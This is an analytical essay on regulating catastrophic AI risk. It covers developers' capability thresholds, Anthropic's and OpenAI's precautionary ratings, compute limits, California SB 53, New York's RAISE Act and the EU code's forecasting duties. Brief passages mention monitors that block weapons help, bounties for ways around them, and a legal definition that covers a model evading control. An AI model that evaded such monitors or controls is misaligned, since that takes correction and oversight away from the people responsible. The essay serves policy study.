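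Tokson recommends the maximin rule whenever a technology carries a "nontrivial risk" of catastrophe. Applying the rule still requires a probability, because someone has to decide whether 0.005% is trivial. He also thinks experts can estimate extinction risk by multiplying the probabilities of its components, each of which has some precedent, but multiplying several rough guesses produces an even rougher one. He cites invasive species that wiped out native ones as a guide to what a superior AI might do to people. The comparison helps explain the worry but provides no frequency to use in a calculation.

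Defenders of forecasting argue that everyone who debates AI policy already relies on some view of the odds, and that calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast others cannot check or compare. Numerical estimates let people see how much they disagree, what evidence would change their minds, and who has been consistently surprised by progress in AI. The American pathogen rules support this argument, since two reviewers can disagree about what "substantial" means without realizing it. But a regulator can accept this argument for writing estimates down and still refuse to let a single estimate determine its decision.

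Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address the danger through policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk were tiny. However, they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction. This claim compares two probabilities of the kind they consider unreliable. They defend holding restrictions to a stricter standard by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Like the revised recombinant DNA guidelines of 1978, this rule does not settle which side is right.

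## AI developers' capability thresholds and the "cannot rule out" standard

Companies that build advanced AI models have to choose safeguards before each release, and they can't wait for forecasters to agree. Most of them rely on capability thresholds. A company names something a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that can do it. The company then doesn't have to estimate the probability of an epidemic before every release, but it still has to choose which capabilities call for stronger safeguards and what to do when tests don't show whether a model has them.

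### From an acceptable risk to a capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a method for setting capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, such as a limit on how much an AI model may raise the annual probability of some catastrophe. It then builds a risk model by tracing the steps from the AI's abilities to the harm and estimating how likely each step is. Finally, it works out the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. The company can then test for that capability instead of estimating the risk. American nuclear regulators use safety goals in a similar way when they decide what to require of all power plants.

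Righetti's model of AI-assisted epidemics shows how this could work. Suppose a company decides that its AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic, and considers only attackers with science degrees. On Righetti's baseline figures, each percentage point the AI adds to graduates' laboratory success rate raises that probability by about 0.03 points. The capability threshold is therefore a gain of about 3 points, from a 1% success rate to 4%. A trial would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this gain, roughly five times as many per group as in the Active Site trial.

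The capability threshold depends heavily on how many graduates would attempt an attack. Righetti assumes 0.03 per million each year, but the median superforecaster among his reviewers gave a range of 0.01 to 1 per million. The threshold rises to a gain of about 10 points at the low end of that range and falls to 0.1 points at the high end. A trial would need at least 150,000 people in each group to detect a gain of 0.1 points.

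### Arguments for estimating the risk

Koessler and colleagues still think companies should set risk thresholds, mainly because the public cares about harm and a capability is only a rough proxy for it. Companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause a disaster and neglect how likely that is, so a capability threshold can be too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has improved its defences.

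A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company treat different dangers consistently. Without one, it might unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. If the company fixes the limit in advance, it can't raise the limit after seeing an inconvenient estimate. A regulator that sets only the limit can leave companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards as the technology changes.

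The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues accept, is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers.

A company that may release a model only if the estimated risk is low has a reason to produce a low estimate. When the inputs are as uncertain as Righetti's, it can do so without lying, by choosing the lower of two defensible figures. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors, and that different people estimate each step. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. These measures would make the overall estimate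 harder to manipulate, but honest assessors would still disagree about attackers.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and limits in other industries vary too widely to offer much guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. An AI regulator that copied an existing limit could therefore set a rule 100,000 times stricter or laxer depending on which industry and country the limit came from.

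Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds, and that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. This is reasonable, but if the estimate is only one of several considerations, outsiders can't tell how much it affected the decision unless the company publishes it and explains the decision.

### If-then commitments

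Developers have mostly published the capability thresholds without the probabilities that would justify them. Their policies consist largely of if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before releasing it, or will hold it back. People who disagree about when models will become dangerous can still agree on such a commitment, because it requires little of the company if no model ever gains the capability.

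*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds clear triggers of this kind at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2025 it required ASL-3 for models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could "meaningfully" help a novice cause severe biological harm. "Significantly" and "meaningfully" are as open to interpretation as "substantial" is in the American pathogen rules.

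Mengesha wants companies to publish both the trigger and the reasoning that leads from a test result to an action. He notes that if a trigger is badly set, false alarms can damage its credibility and create pressure to relax it, or missed warnings can let harm build up. He also cites experiments, modelled on climate policy, in which players must cooperate to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapses when they don't know where the danger point is, even among players who want to cooperate. AI companies may likewise be less willing to hold back if they disagree about which capability is dangerous.

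### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to apply its rule to an unclear case in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The rule required the higher safeguards if a model had reached the capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anyone who wanted to release the model with the weaker safeguards therefore had to show that it was far enough below the threshold.

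In one of the main tests, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. Graders gave the internet-only group an average score of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. It said its best estimates of how such scores translate into real danger came from a probabilistic model, but it published the two limits without the probabilities behind them.

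The table compares Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time.

| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plans, compared with internet only | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
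| Virology questions with images | Experts' average score of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

Opus 4 was below the limit in the planning trial and far below it on the weapons questions, but it exceeded the upper limit on one virology task. Both models beat the experts on the questions with images, but so had an earlier Claude model, and Anthropic considered that test too easy to be informative. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4's result in the planning trial was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

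The trial was too small to give a precise ratio. Anthropic reported the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If those are 95% margins, the true ratio for Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range from just under 1 to about 3, so Anthropic could not have shown from this trial alone that Sonnet 4 was below 2.8 either. Sonnet 4's virology scores were also in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic still judged that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, partly because outside experts found it much like its predecessor. That judgment may well have been right, but it shows that Anthropic tolerated more doubt about Sonnet 4 than about Opus 4.

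The decision did not rest on the test results alone. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that after its previous release it had decided to protect its next top model more strongly, even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became essential and to gain practice in running them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, co-founder Jared Kaplan described the worry that the model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon.

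ASL-3 added separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related help, rewards for people who report ways around these systems, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic expected these protections to increase computing costs moderately and to block some requests by mistake. It said it might remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

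Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether tests of this kind support such decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial with human participants for only one of the seven developers it compares, Anthropic.

### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and do tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway.

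The evidence was mixed. ChatGPT agent scored no better than earlier OpenAI models on virology troubleshooting, although all of them beat the average expert. ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found that it made mistakes that could set them back by months.

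OpenAI further reasoned that its earlier models were already close to High, and that several improvements, each too small to matter alone, could together take a model over the threshold. This reasoning would apply to almost any technology that improves gradually. A company that compared each model only with the one before might never find a step large enough to justify new safeguards.

OpenAI also cautions that its tests show only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or further training might reveal more. A poor score therefore can't show that a model lacks a capability, which makes some version of "cannot rule out" hard to avoid.

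The High rating led OpenAI to train the model to refuse dangerous requests and to flag suspicious ones for expert review. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher's view that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, by the biosecurity organisation NTI, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. The other half of OpenAI's commitment is security, but *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent review, argues that the company's security standard for the High level is so vague that outsiders can hardly check whether it is met.

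OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating, in nearly the same wording, and has since applied it to other models. This made the safeguards routine without anyone having to prove they were necessary, which takes less work than reopening the question at each release. It also means the rating no longer shows how dangerous a particular model is.

In February 2026 OpenAI extended the approach to hacking. It had judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, to be below High in cybersecurity but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. The *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High as well. OpenAI still had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, but said it "cannot rule out the possibility". *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors now look for suspicious activity and redirect high-risk requests to the weaker GPT-5.2.

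Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger claim in public, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). People can easily mistake a cautious assumption for a finding, which was also a weakness of HSE's approach to a chemical that might cause cancer.

### How much doubt is enough

Nobody can follow "cannot rule out" literally, because no finite set of tests excludes every possibility. By the rule of three, a developer who wanted to show that fewer than 1 in 100 novices could succeed with a model's help would need about 300 novices to try and all fail. Even then, a success rate of 1 in 200 would remain possible. Anthropic and OpenAI judged some models to be below their thresholds, so they must have accepted some remaining doubt.

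A break-even calculation like the one for p* shows what determines the acceptable amount. Let c be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, K the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate uses they block, and V the expected harm they would prevent if the model does have it. The safeguards are worth applying if c × V is greater than K, so the break-even amount of doubt is

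c* = K/V

Suppose the safeguards cost $200 million a year. A pessimist thinks they would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if the model has the capability, so c* is 2%. An optimist thinks attackers are so rare that the safeguards would prevent only $100 million. For her, c* is 200%, so she wouldn't pay for them even if she were certain the model had the capability. If both put c at 10%, only the pessimist applies the safeguards.

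Shifting the burden of proof still matters. A company that adds safeguards only when it is 95% confident that a model is dangerous will leave many dangerous models unprotected. If it instead adds them unless it is 95% confident that the model is safe, it will protect many harmless ones, but this is the better policy if safeguards are cheap and the harm is enormous. The choice of 95% over 80% or 99.9% depends on V, which in turn depends on the same disputed estimates of the numbers of attackers and epidemics that capability thresholds were supposed to let companies avoid.

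### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, its highest capability level, in cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities.

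OpenAI thus went from doubt to a finding about hacking in 25 days, whereas it had kept its precautionary ratings in biology from model to model. This may be partly because developers can test hacking more completely. OpenAI's testers use simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out an entire attack. In July 2025, none of the models they tested could do this unless the testers supplied part of the solution. Nobody can safely or ethically run an equivalent test with a biological weapon.

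The finding also affected the release less than the word "Critical" might suggest. OpenAI still released the model, and used the finding to decide who could have which abilities. The probability of harm then depends largely on how well those restrictions work, which a test of the model's capabilities can't measure.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the company's testing, the new version puts less weight on whether a result rules a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons now include CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones.

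The summary describes Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic assessed under the new version, as likely to have crossed CB-1. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, but that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It judged Opus 5 no riskier in this respect than Mythos 5 and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

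The comparison with Mythos 5 works like the Ascot argument about viral DNA, so it is only as reliable as the earlier judgement about Mythos 5, including that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2.

Evidence of this kind tends to favour the conclusion that a model has not crossed a high threshold, because testers need evidence about every step towards a weapon to show that it has, but only one step where the model seems weak to argue that it hasn't. Suppose there are five steps, and testers are 80% sure that the model can help enough with each. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can help enough with all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The testers could correctly report that the model has probably not crossed the threshold, even though they don't expect it to fail at any step. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a 33% chance that it has crossed the threshold would be far too high to ignore.

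### Warning levels in between

Some people who follow these decisions have therefore proposed intermediate warning levels. Developers would keep thresholds like CB-2 as limits but add earlier triggers for partial evidence. A trigger might be based on how much time novices save on one difficult step, or how often an expert has to correct the model's work. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level. Once a model reached a trigger, the developer would have to justify not strengthening its safeguards. Outsiders could also see more easily why the developer had acted.

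Koessler and colleagues discuss setting several risk thresholds, with milder consequences at the lower ones. Crossing a lower one might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outside evaluators. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2025 tests, virology scores between 50% and 80% called for more evaluation.

Milder responses can make agreement easier. Suppose the pessimist and the optimist consider a cheap measure, such as closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, that costs $2 million a year and prevents half as much harm as the full safeguards. The pessimist's break-even doubt is now 0.04% and the optimist's is 4%. If both still put the chance of the dangerous capability at 10%, both will accept the measure, even though they disagree as much as before about the number of attackers.

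The triggers would still need numbers, and each additional level creates another boundary where a noisy test can misclassify a model. A trial as small as the one for Opus 4 could hardly distinguish several levels between 2.8 and 5. Misclassification would matter less if neighbouring levels required only slightly different safeguards. A company might also add warning levels with weak responses and then treat each new warning as routine, as has happened with OpenAI's High rating in biology.

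### When a company will pause

An if-then commitment is strongest when the company will stop if it lacks the promised safeguards. Anthropic weakened this promise in its February 2026 policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Mengesha describes a related clause in Anthropic's proposals that lets a developer lower the required safeguards if a rival passes the same capability threshold without them. He welcomes the clause's openness but points out that it relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm.

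The reasoning behind such exceptions is partly sound. If attackers can use a rival's unprotected model, a pause by one careful company may prevent little harm and may leave the least careful companies in the lead. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring how much a model increases risk, which would normally support this argument. But they also warn that every company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

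Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and releasing any one of the models would add 0.9 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic. Once attackers can use one model, the other two add almost nothing. Each company can correctly argue that pausing would make hardly any difference if the others went ahead, although together they are responsible for the whole increase. A joint pause would prevent the increase, but each company would need to trust the other two to keep to the agreement.

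Anthropic's exception also makes the commitment harder to check. To predict whether the company would pause, outsiders now have to judge how far ahead of its rivals it is, as well as what its model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate.

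## AI laws: compute limits, legal standards and required forecasts

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because it had written the pledge itself. A law could hold every developer to the same rule, whatever its rivals did. But lawmakers know no more than the companies about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so they have looked for rules that don't require knowing that probability. Some people want licences like those for new drugs. The laws examined here instead use substitutes for the probability, such as the amount of computing used to build a model or a legal standard such as "foreseeable and material risk". In the European Union, a code of practice also calls for a forecast from developers.

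### Licensing AI like a drug

At a congressional hearing in 2023, the emeritus professor Gary Marcus called for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. Others proposed licences for training a model, releasing it or running a large data centre. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether this kind of regulation would suit frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models.

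Under approval regulation, as they define it, the regulator makes a firm test its product before taking the next step, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. Many governments use one of these powers without the other, for example by requiring a company to report test results that nobody has to approve. Combining the two makes firms test more, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than they would collect for themselves. It also gives drug companies a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, since much of their profit comes from new products, which will need its approval.

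The FDA can work this way because it knows what it is regulating and who makes it. It can see that trials are taking place, and it looks for known kinds of harm that happen often enough to be counted. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet.

Licensing AI models is difficult partly because nobody has settled what counts as the product. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but a developer may keep training a model after its release, and customers can retrain it or connect it to other software, any of which may change the risk. The regulator could face thousands of applications if every altered version needs a licence, but if none does, the original licence will soon cover models that nobody has tested.

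Safety data also become less informative when the product changes. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect. By the rule of three, the regulator can be 95% confident that the side effect occurs in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. If the patients had instead taken seven slightly different drugs, with about 430 people on each, the regulator could be equally confident only that each drug's rate was below about 1 in 140. An AI model that its developer has changed six times since release presents the same problem, unless someone can show that the changes didn't affect the risk.

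Some of the danger comes before release. A failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and use it. A regulator worried about theft might therefore have to approve the training, before there is a model to test.

The other main difficulty is Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter and Ezell think it is unknown whether anyone can estimate the probabilities of AI's possible harms well enough to regulate by them, and they fear that testers will overlook harms they haven't imagined. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. For AI-assisted epidemics, the unknown probability is the greater problem, because no number of laboratory trials would show a licensing agency how many people would attempt an attack.

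### The case for a licence

Advocates of licensing can answer that drug regulators also started with limited knowledge and powers. A 1906 law let American officials take a drug off the market but not stop a company from launching it. The law added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug works in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft, suggests that AI rules may also be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. If so, governments could try parts of a licensing system and learn from them without committing to a whole new agency.

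A licence also takes effect before any harm occurs, which matters most when the harm would be too large to compensate. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Carpenter and Ezell favour gradual learning, but they concede that society might not easily recover from the worst outcomes and that these risks may justify stricter rules from the start.

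Frontier models are also expensive to train. As long as only a few companies can afford to train them, a regulator can find those companies, partly by looking for very large purchases of computing power. This will become harder if training gets cheaper or companies move abroad.

In some areas of medicine, regulators approve most new drugs on surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for survival or health. A cancer drug may be approved because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. A capability test could serve the same purpose in an AI licence. But doctors can later check whether the patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, while nobody can check in the same way whether models with high virology scores lead to more epidemics. Licensing based on such tests would be a real gain because it would stop companies from abandoning their capability thresholds,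 but the agency would still have to choose the pass mark without knowing what risk it represented.

It would also need many expert staff. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Even the well-established FDA struggles to enforce its demands. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008.

### Counting computation

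The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. But it uses the amount of computation in training, which a developer can calculate, to decide which general-purpose models need the strictest oversight. Officials presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

The Act's compute limit was a way to identify the most advanced models. Under the Act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of such models. The limit applied to only a handful of models when the Act passed, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* by the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reports that it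 still covered every frontier model in July 2025. The limit therefore matches the size of the leading models at that time, but it doesn't measure how likely a model just above it is to cause a disaster.

A compute limit still has practical advantages. Developers know before training starts whether the rules will apply, and outsiders can roughly check this from the size of a developer's data centres. Experts whose estimates of epidemic risk differ a thousandfold can agree on how much computing a company used. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a similar limit of 10^26 operations.

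But the limit soon goes out of date. The EU code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10^25 limit within a few years. They want the European Commission, the EU's executive, to raise the limit, consider measures of capability, or let companies quickly contest the presumption of systemic risk.

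At the same time, better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take about 10^24 in 2026, and the new model would escape the presumption. The same limit can thus become too strict for ordinary large models and too lax for efficient ones. The Commission can designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, but only after someone has identified it.

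The mismatch is worst for biological design tools, AI models that predict or design proteins and other molecules. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the American biotechnology consortium EBRC, calls compute limits "a poor proxy for risk". It tests a limit from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report to the government if they used more than 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological data. The Trump administration has since rescinded the order.

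AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins, took 1.38 × 10^23 operations and was above the limit. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that don't exist in nature, took 2.14 × 10^20, less than a four-hundredth of the limit. Rivera thinks that designing new proteins could create greater hazards than predicting structures, yet RFdiffusion's developers would not have had to report anything. He also cites a benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations, on which GEMME, a model with only a handful of simple parameters, came tenth out of 72 and beat some much larger models.

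These examples are convincing for specialised tools. The EU and California limits would not cover them either, because those limits are far higher and apply only to general-purpose models. Large language models trained with more compute have usually been more capable, so a compute limit is a reasonable way to decide which of them to examine more closely. Even so, it is only a rough guide to whether a model has a dangerous capability, and it does not show whether harm will follow.

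Rivera would replace compute limits with capability thresholds. He acknowledges that researchers have few suitable tests for biological design tools, and that existing performance scores are hard to translate into risk. His proposal would probably identify the right models more often, but an agency couldn't enforce it until researchers had developed suitable tests.

### "Foreseeable and material"

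A law that uses a compute limit to decide which companies it covers must also define the risk those companies should look for. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in a public database of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

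The law defines the severity precisely but gives no figure for the probability. By contrast, HSE's limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. Even with such a limit, experts could disagree about whether a model exceeded it. The quartiles of the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic forecasts are 0.005% and 1% a year, one below 0.02% and the other above, although the forecasts cover every human cause and a single model's share would be smaller.

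Under California's SB 53, the developer makes the first judgment of risk. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. No official has to approve the release. The state's Attorney General enforces these requirements, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill.

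A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but it has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose two companies have models with identical test results. One relies on forecasters who put the risk at 0.005% and calls it immaterial, while the other relies on forecasters who put it at 1% and calls it material. The Attorney General would struggle to prove that either statement was unreasonable, because each company could call respected experts as witnesses.

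This vagueness does less damage than the undefined "substantial risk" in the American pathogen rules, because in California the phrase mainly affects what a company must examine and disclose. Under this part of the law, an official can't stop a model's release by reading "material" more strictly, even if they think the risk is far too high.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a narrower standard for liability, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If "probable" means more likely than not, a 1% annual chance of an epidemic falls far short of the standard. A court might read the phrase more loosely, to mean a result that a sensible developer would have foreseen. The court would also be ruling after the disaster, when almost any route to it seems more probable than it did before.

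The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also barred a large developer from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This is a stronger rule than California's, because it can forbid a release. It is also closer to the break-even test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a well-known American case on negligence, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner should take a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability p of an accident times the loss L. In symbols, the owner is careless if

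p > B/L

The right-hand side has the same form as the break-even probability p*, with the cost of the precaution in place of the benefit of the activity. A court using the formula to decide whether releasing an AI model was unreasonable would need a value for p, and the two sides could offer values hundreds of times apart. New York amended its RAISE Act before finalizing it in 2026, and the changes brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

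In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that lawmakers begin with general principles for frontier AI and make them more specific later, because nobody understands the risks well yet. They observe that specific rules are easier to enforce but quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Their recommendation depends on regulators and third parties closely watching how developers apply the principles, and on governments urgently building up their own expertise. They assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, so a developer that interprets a vague principle alone can be expected to choose a convenient meaning. California's law uses broad terms but provides rather little of this close supervision. From 2027, the state's technology department will review the definitions of frontier models and companies every year, but it has no duty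 to say what "material" means.

### A forecast as a legal duty

The EU has gone further by asking developers to predict their own progress. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

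A company that signs the code must divide each of the main risks into tiers. The tiers must be "measurable" and based on what a model can do, though the company may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. The company then explains what makes a risk acceptable, which safeguards each tier requires, and how large a safety margin it allows for errors. It may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

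CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide how much risk to accept but must set their criteria in advance. A company therefore can't relax its standard after an unfavourable test result just before a release. It can still choose a lenient standard at the start if it can justify the choice to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.

The code also calls for an estimate of the probability and severity of each risk, but not necessarily in numbers. A company may write "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the severity. Words are convenient when nobody has a reliable figure, but they let two companies describe risks that differ a thousandfold in the same way, as assessors could under the British biosafety rules.

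The code separately requires the company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". The company must state its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other developers. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, has published a template for these frameworks with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

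It is sensible to require developers to forecast when a model will reach a capability tier, because tiers and safeguards that a company plans a year ahead are likely to be better than those it improvises in the week of a release. Such a forecast can also be checked against whether the model reached the tier, unlike a forecast about a one-in-a-million epidemic. But experts have been wrong about such milestones by more than five years, and an honest developer may have to give a very wide range.

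### A 20% to 80% chance

Suppose a developer's best model is in the second of four tiers for biological weapons, and the developer gives a 20% to 80% chance that it will have a model in the third tier within a year. This is a range of probabilities for one date, not a range of dates or a single distribution. The word "may" suggests that other formats are possible, though, and the developer could easily convert it into a range of dates. If the chance stayed constant over time, the developer would have an even chance of reaching the tier within about three years at 20% a year, or within about five months at 80%.

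The table shows what the developer would have to do under the code.

| Duty | When it applies | Effect of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the timeline and give reasons | Always, for each risk with tiers | The forecast fulfils the duty if the developer explains it |
| Describe the safeguards for each tier | Always | None |
| Review the framework early | Its adequacy is in doubt, for example because a model is "likely" to gain materially new capabilities | Depends on whether 20% or 80% is right |
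| Act before proceeding | A model's risk is unacceptable, or it is "reasonably foreseeable" that it soon will be | Depends on the model, the safeguards and the meaning of "soon" |
| Apply the safeguards for the third tier | A model reaches the tier | None until then |

The forecast alone doesn't oblige the developer to delay a release or build any safeguard. It could matter for the early review, but if "likely" means more than 50%, the range includes both chances that qualify, such as 80%, and chances that don't, such as 20%. Even if an early review were required, the developer would only have to bring forward a review that it must carry out at least once every 12 months. That review must consider how the company expects to develop its models over the following 12 months, so it should cover a forecast of this kind.

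The duty to act before proceeding is stronger, because it can mean restricting a model or keeping it off the market. But it concerns the risks of a particular model, and a forecast about a future model does not make the current one unsafe. The duty might apply if the developer expected to upgrade the current model into the third tier next month. Even then, it would depend on whether the planned safeguards would make the upgraded model's risk acceptable, since a model can reach a tier without exceeding the company's own risk limits.

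The AI Office could not later show from the outcome that the forecast was wrong, because both ends of the developer's range allow for either reaching the third tier after eight months or failing to reach it. Reaching the tier would be some evidence for 80% over 20%, since it is four times as likely at the higher figure, but the developer never committed itself to 20%.

A long series of such forecasts would be more revealing. If the chance is at least 20% each time, a developer has less than a 5% chance of missing the tier 14 times in a row, assuming the results are independent. A company making four forecasts a year would need three and a half years to reach 14. Independence is also doubtful, because one unusually capable model might pass several tiers at once and make several forecasts fail together.

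A precise forecast is easier to fault. If the developer had put the chance at 2% and then reached the tier in March, the AI Office could reasonably ask what the developer had overlooked. Its lawyers may therefore prefer a range of 20% to 80%, even if its scientists could give a narrower one. The code does not reward a narrower range, although it would be more useful to officials who have to prepare for the model.

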